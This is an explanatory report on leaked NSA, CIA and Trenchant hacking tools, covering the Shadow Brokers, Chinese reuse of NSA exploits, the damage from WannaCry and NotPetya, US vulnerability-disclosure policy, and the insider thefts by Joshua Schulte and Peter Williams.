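The case for Russian involvement rests mostly on how the group behaved. It published the tools, whereas a criminal would more likely have sold them quietly, and the first release came while the United States was blaming Russia for hacking the Democratic Party. The group also released its files over many months, as had happened with the Democrats' emails. Snowden read the first release as a warning that somebody could prove the United States was responsible for attacks launched from the compromised server. *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* (Schneier, 2021) describes the publishers as Russian hackers who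 are "probably government affiliated".

None of this is direct evidence. Reuters' sources said in 2016 that Russian involvement was presumed but that investigators had not conclusively established it. The auction and the subscriptions could have been a cover, or the group may have wanted money and been bad at getting it. One of its posts joked about Russian security officers becoming hackers at night, which could be a boast or an attempt to mislead. David Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said in 2019 that he didn't know whether anybody but the Russians knew the answer, and that even Russian involvement was uncertain.

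Russian intelligence remains the most plausible publisher, but the evidence does not point to a single route by which the tools got out. The first archive probably came from a staging server, and at least some of the rest probably came from another source, perhaps an insider or a theft from an insider.

Because the NSA did not know how the tools had leaked, it had to suspect hundreds of people who had been able to access the code. It gave employees polygraph tests, suspended some of them, and asked some TAO staff to hand over their passports. By late 2017 it was still replacing much of its arsenal and had started fewer new operations. Some veterans saw projects they had worked on for a decade shut down because the Shadow Brokers had published the implants behind them.

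### A Chinese copy of an NSA exploit

At least two Chinese groups had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. The better documented case involves EpMe, one of the four DanderSpritz exploits. EpMe dates from 2013 or earlier and gives an attacker who already has a foothold on a Windows machine full control of it. The US defence company Lockheed Martin caught somebody exploiting the flaw that EpMe used. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the attack to a Chinese group known as APT31. Itkin and Cohen found that APT31's exploit, which they named Jian, was a copy of EpMe.

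They made the discovery by accident while studying Chinese exploits, when they noticed that Jian used an unusual table of settings for different versions of Windows. They searched for the same table elsewhere and found it in two files from the April 2017 leak, EpMe and EpMo. The match alone did not prove who had copied whom, but Jian's code contained several signs that its developers were working with code they had not written.

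The clearest sign of copying is that Jian contains code for running on Windows 2000, although the flaw it exploits never existed in that version. EpMe has the same code because it shares a component with EpMo, which does work on Windows 2000. APT31 had no known reason to write this code and seems to have copied the component without knowing what it was for. Jian's developers also began renumbering the codes for Windows service packs but stopped halfway, so zero stood for both a valid version and an error. They left in a debugging message about an "overflow", which is a different kind of flaw from the one Jian exploits.

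The exploit inside Jian carries a compilation date of 27 October 2014, and the finished tool dates from May 2015. Such dates can be forged, but these match a folder name left in the file. If they are right, APT31 had the NSA's exploit more than two years before the leak. Lockheed Martin's involvement suggests the group may have used it against an American target.

Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had the actual files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions. They suggested, without choosing between the possibilities, that the group might have captured them during an NSA attack on a Chinese target or on another network APT31 was watching, or by breaking into the NSA's own attack infrastructure. An operator normally needs only the version that matches the target, so finding both on a staging server would be a simple explanation, though captures from several machines would also explain it.

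### How capture differs from theft

Buckeye, the Chinese group whose use of NSA-linked tools Symantec reported in 2019, seems to have had fewer of them. Symantec's *Buckeye* dates the earliest known attack to 31 March 2016, against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. It installed a version of DoublePulsar using its own tool, Bemstour, which exploited two Windows flaws.

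One of these was the flaw behind EternalRomance. To use it, an attacker also has to learn how the target's memory is laid out, and each of the NSA's exploits had its own way of doing this. Buckeye used a different method, which relied on a zero-day that Microsoft did not patch until March 2019. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only a few of the NSA's tools. Itkin and Cohen thought Buckeye had probably reconstructed EternalRomance from recorded network traffic and then improved it.

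Symantec considered it less likely that Buckeye had found a poorly secured NSA server or received the tools from a rogue insider. Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar is some evidence that the two groups, Buckeye and the Shadow Brokers, had different sources. It included code, missing from the leaked copy, for running on Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012 R2, which Microsoft released in October 2013. It also had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the original developers might have added. Buckeye therefore probably got a later version than the Shadow Brokers did, which would make sense if it was recording attacks as they happened.

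An adversary who captures tools in use gets only those an operator has used against them or somewhere they can see. Recorded traffic may be enough to recover a network exploit like EternalRomance. EpMe runs on a machine the attacker has already entered, so the adversary would have to recover it from the machine's disk or memory, or from traffic if the operator sent it unprotected. With either exploit, the adversary may have to rebuild missing parts without a manual. A thief who reaches the stockpile gets the manuals, the control software and exploits that nobody has used yet, as the Shadow Brokers did.

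Capture is also harder to notice, because the owner has no break-in to find. The first sign may be somebody else using the tool, and even that is easy to misread. Microsoft attributed Jian to China without knowing that the exploit had come from the NSA. The original became public less than three weeks later, but nobody reported the connection for four years. Buckeye apparently disappeared in mid-2017, but somebody was still using its tools in September 2018, and Symantec could not tell whether it was Buckeye or another group that had inherited them.

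## How much of WannaCry and NotPetya was due to the leak?

Two major attacks used the leaked exploit EternalBlue within eleven weeks of its publication on 14 April 2017. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted English hospitals, came in May. NotPetya, a more destructive program, hit Ukraine in June and spread to companies around the world. Without the leak, WannaCry would probably have stayed small, but NotPetya would probably have done much of its damage anyway, because it reached its first victims through tax software and then spread using stolen passwords as well as EternalBlue.

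### How a program can spread without anyone's help

EternalBlue lets an attacker run code on a vulnerable Windows computer that they can reach over a network. The attacker doesn't need a password, and the attack works even if nobody is using the computer. Many other attacks need somebody to make a mistake, such as opening an infected attachment. Windows machines share files and printers through a protocol called Server Message Block (SMB), and a machine that offers this service listens for requests from others. EternalBlue sends malformed requests that Windows mishandled in the oldest version of the protocol.

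The attacker could then install DoublePulsar, a small NSA backdoor that runs in the core of Windows and therefore has a high level of control. It accepts three commands, which check that it is there, remove it, or run whatever program the attacker sends. NSA operators used EternalBlue against targets they had chosen, but WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Each infected machine automatically looked for others with the flaw, broke into them and copied the ransomware across. The criminals added this self-spreading ability and the NSA never intended it, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post story from May 2017.

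Other people were using the leaked tools well before WannaCry. A week after the leak, one count suggested that DoublePulsar was on more than 10,000 Windows computers, and a later count exceeded 200,000.

### Microsoft's patch came a month before the leak

| Date (2017) | Days after the patch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0 | Microsoft patches the flaw in the versions of Windows it still supports |
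| 14 April | 31 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue and DoublePulsar |
| 12 May | 59 | WannaCry begins |
| 13 May | 60 | Microsoft releases emergency patches for Windows XP and other old versions |
| 27 June | 105 | NotPetya begins |

The NSA had been using EternalBlue for more than five years by the time of WannaCry. One former employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Early versions crashed so many targets that staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, after the blue screen Windows shows when it crashes. For a time, operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret.

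The NSA eventually warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen, but it is unclear when. A former senior official told the Post that after the first Shadow Brokers release, in August 2016, the Obama administration decided that the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should alert the affected companies. If that decision covered EternalBlue, about seven months passed before the patch. But it may have covered only the firewall exploits that the group had just published. In that case, the NSA could have warned Microsoft as late as January 2017, when the group's directory listing showed that it had the agency's main Windows tools. Microsoft would neither confirm nor deny that the NSA was its source, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

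Because of the warning, EternalBlue was an n-day rather than a zero-day when it became public. If Microsoft had patched it only after the leak, and had taken 25 days as it did with EpMo, users would have had three days to install the patch before WannaCry began. Microsoft might have moved faster for such a serious flaw, but the attackers might also have moved faster.

Most customers had no way of knowing how urgent the March patch was. Microsoft usually credits whoever reported a flaw, but this time it named nobody, and no senior official told the public the patch was especially important. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the lack of warning was the real failure and that the NSA and Microsoft had otherwise handled the disclosure properly.

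### WannaCry's 200,000 computers

WannaCry began on a Friday, first in Britain and Spain, and spread at up to 10,000 computers an hour, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The National Audit Office put the total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. SC Magazine reported more than 300,000 computers, and KAXE (2017), an American radio station, reported 150 countries. Victims included Russia's Interior Ministry and tax offices in Brazil. The case study puts the losses at about $4 billion and other estimates are as high as $8 billion, but neither figure comes with a calculation that readers can check.

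According to the National Audit Office, WannaCry disrupted 80 hospital and similar trusts in England. It infected 34 of them and locked them out of devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice in time. The worm also infected 603 other health service organisations, 595 of them family doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

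NHS England counted 6,912 appointments cancelled because of WannaCry. It used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate that the real total was more than 19,000, and did not plan to count the rest. Neither figure includes appointments with family doctors, which nobody recorded. The Department of Health did not know how much the disruption had cost, but said that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom.

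The attack could have been much worse. Before locking a machine, WannaCry tried to contact a web address, and it went ahead only if nothing answered. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher made the address respond, which stopped the worm from locking any more devices that could reach the address. By mid-September the health service had found a further 92 organisations, including 21 trusts, with systems that had contacted the address. Some may have done so during their own security work, but others had probably caught the worm after it had stopped locking devices.

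A worm called EternalRocks, which appeared the same month, used seven of the NSA's exploits and had no kill switch. It carried no ransomware, so it did little visible damage. WannaCry's harm was limited partly because a programmer had included a kill switch and a researcher found it within a day.

The US government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, after governments had spent months investigating the attack. Much of the evidence behind such attributions is secret.

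### NotPetya started with tax software

The attackers delivered NotPetya through M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian businesses use to pay their taxes. About a million businesses had it, roughly 80 percent of those in the country, according to Steinberg and colleagues. The attackers reportedly stole an employee's password at the firm that makes M.E.Doc and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid backdoors in the program's updates, which let them into the systems of customers who followed the usual advice to install updates.

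Once inside a network, NotPetya could use EternalBlue to reach machines without the March patch. It also used Mimikatz, a tool that the French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote in 2011 to show that Windows passwords were easy to steal. A Windows feature kept users' encrypted passwords in memory along with the key, so a program with administrator rights could read them. If an administrator had logged in to an infected machine, NotPetya could use the administrator's password to enter other machines on the network, including patched ones.

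NotPetya showed victims a ransom demand for $300, but its developers had not kept track of the codes needed to unlock the files. Its real purpose was to destroy data. Britain blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018 and the United States did so hours later, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Researchers attribute the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, which suggests that its developers could not control where it spread.

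The shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa to file its Ukrainian taxes. From there NotPetya spread through the company's global network within minutes, and staff took about two hours to disconnect everything. The malware stopped work at 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals and disabled its booking system. Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

Maersk had the most trouble restoring its domain controllers, about 150 servers that control who can use which system. They were set up to restore one another, but NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline during the attack. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to Britain by way of Nigeria.

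Maersk's IT executives had warned about old operating systems, poor patching and a network with too few internal barriers. The company had budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out. The redesign did not count towards the IT executives' bonuses.

### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. Steinberg and colleagues attribute the figure to a White House assessment, but the White House has not published a breakdown or a method. In its public statement in February 2018, it mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage", according to The Cipher Brief's *Sanctions for NotPetya?*.

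Tom Johansmeyer, who researches cyber insurance, tried to trace the total losses from NotPetya for the Irregular Warfare Initiative and could find only about $4.9 billion. He counted up to $560 million in Ukraine, about $1.7 billion at the drug company Merck, $1 billion at the delivery company FedEx, $300 million at Maersk and $1.3 billion at a group of others. He assumed that companies which had not published a figure had lost little. That assumption is reasonable for large listed companies, which have to disclose serious losses, but less so for private firms and public bodies.

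Even the Ukrainian figure is weak. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces it to a remark by Ukraine's finance minister, who gave 0.5 percent of national output as his "boldest assumption". Other researchers then treated this upper limit as an estimate. The security company ESET found that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with these sums unless ESET was counting infected machines rather than money.

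Estimates for individual companies differ as well:

| Company | Crosignani and colleagues | Steinberg and colleagues | Irregular Warfare Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | $300 million | $250–300 million | $300 million |
| Merck | $670 million | $870 million | About $1.7 billion, from insurance data |
| FedEx | $400 million | $400 million | $1 billion |

The figures in the first column come from *Pirates without Borders*, in which Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) studied how the losses from NotPetya spread to other businesses. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles and identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, with total reported costs of about $1.8 billion. They then used a database of nearly a million business relationships to find these companies' customers and examined how those customers' profits changed.

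The customers lost about $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies that NotPetya hit. The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Many borrowed more from their banks to get through the disruption, and some later switched to other suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' own suppliers.

This is a revised estimate. The first version of the study put customers' losses at $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*). The difference shows how much such a calculation depends on its assumptions. Direct and customer losses in the revised version total about $9 billion, but this does not confirm the White House figure, which is older and presumably counts different things. The study also left out hospitals, government agencies, and firms in Ukraine and Russia.

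The $10 billion figure is best treated as a rough official guess. Several billion dollars of damage is well documented, and the total could exceed $10 billion if it includes customers' losses.

### What would have happened without the leak?

Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until April 2017, argued in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (2017) that the attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya had their own goals and would have found other vulnerabilities if the leaked ones had not been available. This argument is more convincing for NotPetya.

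An earlier version of WannaCry appeared in February 2017, two months before the leak, and did not cause a global outbreak. The version that did was a worm built on EternalBlue. Its developers could in theory have found the flaw by comparing the code before and after Microsoft's March patch, then written their own exploit. This would probably have been difficult, because the NSA's own engineers needed several years to make EternalBlue stable. Ledgett called WannaCry "poorly executed", and people who struggled with the ransomware would probably not have built a comparable exploit in the 59 days between the patch and the outbreak.

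However, without the patch WannaCry would have been far worse, and Microsoft wrote the patch only because the NSA had lost the exploit. If nobody had stolen EternalBlue, the flaw would have remained unpatched for as long as the NSA wanted to use it, and anyone who found the flaw or captured the exploit in the meantime could have attacked every Windows machine that had the service switched on. The theft therefore led to a fix, but the publication gave criminals a working exploit to use against everyone who had not installed it.

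Many organisations had not installed the patch. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. It said that even unpatched organisations could have avoided infection by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly. In May 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that technology companies and their customers share responsibility for security. He acknowledged that updates can be a "formidable practical challenge" for organisations with complicated systems. A hospital may need to check that its medical equipment will still work before updating a computer.

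Ledgett placed more of the responsibility on customers and said that WannaCry had exploited Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Emptywheel (2017), a national security blog, criticised him for this. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which supports the criticism, at least for the health service.

NotPetya depended on the NSA's code much less than WannaCry did. The GRU got into Ukrainian companies through M.E.Doc, which gave it access to a large share of the country's businesses before it used EternalBlue. Neither the code that destroyed the data nor Mimikatz came from the NSA. Ledgett wrote that stolen passwords, rather than an exploit, had caused the primary damage.

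Ledgett gave no numbers to support this, and he had an interest in playing down the NSA's part. The two methods also worked together. NotPetya could use EternalBlue to take over an unpatched machine, use Mimikatz to find an administrator's password there, and then use that password to spread to machines that EternalBlue could not exploit. One unpatched computer could therefore expose an otherwise well-maintained network. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many machines NotPetya reached by each route, and such a count would not show how many of the stolen passwords came from machines that EternalBlue had compromised.

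A version of NotPetya without EternalBlue would still have destroyed data at many Ukrainian companies. It would probably have reached some foreign networks as well, but more slowly and less completely. The design of a company's network also made a large difference to the damage. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully connected. Maersk's network was more open, and an infection at a single office in Odesa brought down terminals on other continents.

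People wrongly blamed the leak for at least one later attack. In May 2019 The New York Times linked EternalBlue to a ransomware attack that had frozen thousands of the city of Baltimore's computers. Nicole Perlroth, one of the article's two reporters, later wrote that the ransomware had not spread with EternalBlue. The mistake was understandable because millions of machines were still vulnerable to EternalBlue in late 2018, more than a year after the patch.

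### Should the NSA have told Microsoft sooner?

Smith published his post two days after WannaCry began and blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities. He compared the leak to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report vulnerabilities to software makers instead of keeping, selling or using them. Bruce Schneier had similarly argued after the first Shadow Brokers release that the NSA was leaving everyone's computers unsafe by hoarding flaws in products that Americans use too.

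Microsoft's position was partly self-serving. Alex Abdo of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute objected that the company was shifting blame for a flaw in its own product. Others criticised it for offering fixes for older versions of Windows only to customers who paid for extended support, until WannaCry forced it to give them to everyone.

Ledgett replied that disclosing everything would be "unilateral disarmament". He wrote that the United States uses such tools to protect its forces in war zones and disrupt terrorist plots, and that other governments would not give up theirs in return. In his version of the missile comparison, software makers built the warhead by writing flawed code, customers built the rocket motor by failing to patch, and the ransomware was the guidance system. Lawfare's *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* had already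 made another argument against wide disclosure in 2016, that telling a company about a flaw can also reveal to an adversary what the agency knows.

These are good arguments against disclosing every flaw, but as Emptywheel pointed out, most of Ledgett's opponents were not asking for that. The harder question is whether the NSA should have kept EternalBlue. It gave access to an enormous number of computers, so it was very valuable to the agency, but losing it would do unusual harm. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, called the decision a "balancing act" for this reason. The NSA's staff understood the danger, and one former employee said that if a target had discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

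Ledgett and other officials have defended the system by saying the NSA discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it finds. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave the same figure for the government as a whole in November 2017, and that Edward Snowden and other critics called it not very meaningful. The critics are right that a percentage means little on its own, because an agency could disclose nine minor flaws, keep one like EternalBlue and still reach 90 percent.

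The U.S. government decides whether to disclose or keep the flaws it finds through an interagency review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Before 2014 the NSA largely made the choice on its own and probably kept dozens of flaws a year, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an article in a Columbia University journal. In 2014 the Obama administration brought in other agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security.

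The Trump administration published the government's rules for disclosing software flaws on 15 November 2017, five months after NotPetya, in a charter titled *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The charter makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using a flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. A board of officials from the intelligence agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury considers how severe the flaw is and how many people it could affect. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it has to review the decision every year.

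The charter's annual review would have been its most useful rule for EternalBlue, which the NSA had been using since at least early 2012. But the charter applies to "newly discovered" flaws, and the NSA had found this one before the White House took charge of the process. Nobody has said publicly whether any board ever considered it. The charter also exempts flaws that the government obtained under agreements restricting disclosure, such as a contract with an exploit seller.

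If the NSA had disclosed the flaw earlier, it would have lost years of intelligence that its staff considered exceptional, and some infections would still have happened. Even if Microsoft had patched the flaw in 2014, some hospitals would still have been running unpatched machines in 2017. There would have been far fewer of these machines, though, because three years of routine updates and replacements would have reached many computers that were not updated in the two months between the actual patch and WannaCry. The case for telling Microsoft is strongest for the period after August 2016, when the NSA knew that somebody had its tools and could no longer count on keeping them secret.

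Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA from 2005 to 2014, would not comment on EternalBlue itself. He defended keeping some flaws secret but said the government had to protect its tools much better: "You had somebody stealing you blind."

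## How did insiders take exploits from the CIA and from the contractor Trenchant?

On 7 March 2017, five weeks before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began publishing files about the hacking tools of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). It called the collection Vault 7. Nobody has established how the NSA lost its tools, but in 2022 a jury found that Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had taken the CIA's files. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

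Peter Williams, who sold exploits from the US defence contractor Trenchant to a Russian broker, pleaded guilty in 2025. Like Schulte, he worked on the network where his employer kept its exploits and had unusually wide access to it. Schulte gave what he stole to a publisher, so the CIA learned of the theft when the public did. Williams sold in secret, and Trenchant didn't hear that any of its code had leaked for two and a half years.

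### How Schulte copied the CIA's archive

From 2012 to 2016 Schulte wrote software for the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that spies on foreign governments and terrorist organisations by hacking them. For a time he also administered one of the servers on which the unit built its tools. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, which summarises the trial evidence, managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with another developer. In April he used his administrator powers to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. The unit's leaders noticed, warned him and ordered the transfer of administrator powers from the developers to another division.

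Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it stayed open after he lost his privileges. On the evening of 20 April, when the other developers had gone home, he used that session to restore his privileges, get into the backups and copy the unit's tool archives. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the stolen archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer, using anonymity software that WikiLeaks recommends to leakers, and wiped the computer's hard drives on 5 May.

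The trial also produced evidence that he had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his CIA workstation and that the backup file he copied was already months old, according to Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020). He took steps to make sure that a terabyte of data had transferred properly.

Prosecutors said Schulte wanted revenge for how the CIA had responded to his security breaches. WikiLeaks said its source wanted a public debate about whether the agency's hacking exceeded its powers. The trial evidence fits the prosecutors' account better, because the theft came within weeks of the dispute at work.

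The FBI interviewed Schulte and searched his New York apartment in March 2017, the month WikiLeaks started publishing. At his first trial, in March 2020, the jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the theft. His lawyers had argued that the CIA's network was so insecure that others could have taken the files. In July 2022, a second jury convicted him of stealing the files and passing them to WikiLeaks. A third trial, in September 2023, dealt with images of child sexual abuse that agents had found on his computer.

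Most of Schulte's 40-year sentence was for the leak, according to Fortune (2024). RCFP, a US group that defends press freedom, called it the longest sentence so far for disclosing national defence information outside traditional spying for a state. In 2018, after his arrest, he used mobile phones smuggled into jail to email a reporter classified details about the unit's network and the size of its teams.

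### What the CIA found when it investigated itself

The CIA finished an internal report on the leak in October 2017. Parts of it became public on 16 June 2020, when Senator Ron Wyden attached a redacted version to a letter criticising the intelligence agencies' security. The *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) described the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history. The CIA could only estimate that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

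The estimate was so wide because the unit's development network, DevLAN, did not record what its users did and had no thorough audit of its servers. The agency's main office network had such monitoring. DevLAN was one of many systems that individual teams ran for their own missions, and the CIA largely let those teams police themselves.

Other weaknesses closely match Schulte's method. Staff shared administrator passwords, so a password did not reliably identify its user. The network had no effective controls on removable media such as thumb drives. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely, which helps explain why a months-old backup was there to copy. Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, so one person could reach far more of them than his work required.

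The report criticised a culture that had put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, and said the agency had failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs about staff. The unit had also neglected to prepare for the possibility that its tools would become public. The report did not blame the unit's current managers, since most had joined after the theft and DevLAN had complied with all the CIA's requirements at the time.

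The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the finished versions of the unit's tools, which were kept in a better-protected folder called Gold. WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when newer and easier ones were in Gold, and the folder's size, several terabytes, would have made it hard to copy. The Justice Department later said that Schulte had stolen the "entire" development archives, which may be a looser description or may reflect later evidence. If the task force was right, stronger protection for one folder kept the most usable part of the stockpile from WikiLeaks, even though the network around it was poorly secured.

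The task force wrote that the CIA did not realise it had lost the data until WikiLeaks announced it, about ten and a half months after the theft. But in March 2017 US officials told Reuters they had known of a breach since late 2016. They may have suspected a problem without knowing what was missing, and the task force had little reason to exaggerate the agency's ignorance. The task force also wrote that if a state had received the files and kept them secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

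### Why Vault 7 did less visible damage than the NSA leak

WikiLeaks made 26 releases between March and November 2017. The first contained 7,818 web pages and 943 attachments. An internal CIA audit counted 91 compromised tools out of more than 500 in use in 2016. According to the Justice Department, the leak cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars, put its personnel at risk and immediately damaged its ability to collect intelligence. The department gave no breakdown of the cost. Judge Jesse Furman said at the sentencing that probably nobody would ever know the full extent of the damage, but that he had no doubt it was "massive".

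The Vault 7 leak mostly damaged the CIA. It led to nothing like WannaCry, although Vault 7 and the Shadow Brokers leak behind that attack came out in the same spring and both exposed U.S. government tools.

One reason is that WikiLeaks published mostly documents. By October 2017 it had described 35 tools in detail, largely through user manuals and training guides, with only limited source code. It said it would hold back the code for the weapons until people agreed on how to analyse and disarm them. Criminals who downloaded Vault 7 in March therefore had instructions for programs they did not have, whereas the Shadow Brokers' files in April included a working exploit and the software to launch it.

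A manual can still expose a flaw, as the Vault 7 documents did for Cisco's network switches, the devices that connect the computers in an organisation. Cisco's engineers studied the documents and found that an outsider could take over more than 300 models by sending malformed instructions through Telnet, an old system for remote administration. The company warned its customers on 17 March 2017, before it had a patch, and advised them to disable Telnet. In April a security researcher, Artem Kondratenko, published an exploit he had developed for one of the models with help from the CIA's notes. Cisco released its fixes on 8 May, 52 days after the warning.

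For about four weeks, a working exploit was public and the flaw was unpatched. No large attack is known to have followed. Customers could protect their switches by turning off Telnet, an old service, and an attacker still had to find a switch that accepted Telnet connections and adapt the exploit to it.

The CIA's tools were also poorly suited to mass attacks. Many of them supported what the Justice Department calls human-enabled operations, in which a person with access to the target's network helps install the software. Weeping Angel, which turned certain smart televisions into listening devices, needed somebody to plug in a USB stick. Sonic Screwdriver used a device plugged into a Mac to bypass the password protecting its start-up process. Brutal Kangaroo used infected thumb drives to reach computers not connected to other networks. Such tools are very useful to a spy who can get an agent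 into a building, but much less so to a ransomware gang that wants to infect thousands of machines remotely.

Some of the published tools had wider uses. Pandemic, for example, ran on a Windows file server and replaced files with malware as other computers downloaded them. But the attacker needed some other way to take control of the server first, whereas EternalBlue itself provided a way into a computer, which made a worm possible.

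Quick patching is a weaker explanation for why the CIA leak did less damage than WannaCry. Apple said within a day of the first release that it had already fixed many of the flaws. The files dated from 2013 to 2016, so most of those fixes had come through ordinary updates. One tool for intercepting text messages worked only on Android versions 4.0 to 4.3, which were several years old. Companies were slower to fix the remaining flaws after the leak. WikiLeaks offered software makers the technical details under a disclosure plan, but by its own account only Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had received them by 19 March. WikiLeaks blamed the delay on conflicts of interest at companies with classified government work. WannaCry spread widely even though Microsoft had already patched the flaw it used.

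Working code and the ability to spread therefore mattered more than the speed of the patches. In one case, attackers reportedly did reuse CIA code after WikiLeaks published it. In November 2017 WikiLeaks released the source code of Hive, a system the agency's implants used to send back stolen information and receive commands, disguised as ordinary web traffic to harmless-looking sites. In January 2023 Netlab, a research team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, reported that it had captured a backdoor built from that code, which it named xdr33. The attackers had installed it through a known flaw in equipment made by the US company F5, and it used a forged security certificate in Kaspersky's name.

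Netlab caught its first sample of malware based on Hive in October 2022, almost five years after the code became public. Hacking Team's firmware implant took about as long to turn up in known attacks. Like that implant, Hive did not depend on any one flaw, so anyone with a fresh exploit could use it. Hive's known use was small, though, which supports the view that most of the CIA's tools would have interested spies more than criminals even if WikiLeaks had published all the code.

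### How Williams sold Trenchant's exploits

Trenchant finds zero-days and builds exploits for the US government and its close allies. The defence company L3Harris created it in 2018 by merging Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. Azimuth was known for the tool the FBI used to unlock the iPhone of a man who carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. Williams, an Australian, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA. He joined one of the two firms in 2016 and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

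By then Williams had been stealing from the company for two and a half years. In April 2022 he set up an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and approached Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that advertises the Russian government as a customer. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), says he stole seven trade secrets between April 2022 and June 2025 and passed on an eighth that summer.

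Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Williams copied files from it onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Sydney and Washington. He moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or to Trenchant, and sent them to the broker. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), published on Kim Zetter's news site Zero Day, takes these details from the facts Williams admitted when he pleaded guilty. He was also a "super user" who could see all the network's data, activity and logs, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

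Each sale had a written contract. The broker agreed to pay about $240,000 for the first exploit, and more once it had confirmed that the exploit worked and if Williams kept it working after software updates. One contract provided for at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In September 2023 Operation Zero announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. Williams signed a $2 million contract that December. The last deal, in June 2025, was for $500,000, with $300,000 due at once. The eight contracts were worth about $4 million in all, and he collected about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency.

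Hacking Team had paid at most $45,000 for a Flash exploit. The prices suggest that Williams was selling exploits of a quality Hacking Team could rarely afford, though they don't measure inflation because they come from different years and cover different kinds of target.

In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of the company's code. Trenchant confirmed that a seller outside the United States was offering a component of one of its products, and it opened an internal inquiry. It assigned Williams to oversee the investigator. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

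On a video call in February 2025, Williams told a developer in the London office that the company suspected him of working for another firm. Trenchant later fired the developer, who heard from colleagues that the company believed he had stolen exploits for the Chrome browser. He denied this to TechCrunch, a technology news site, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while the company blamed a subordinate for what Williams had done. The court record does not establish whether Williams arranged for the subordinate to be blamed.

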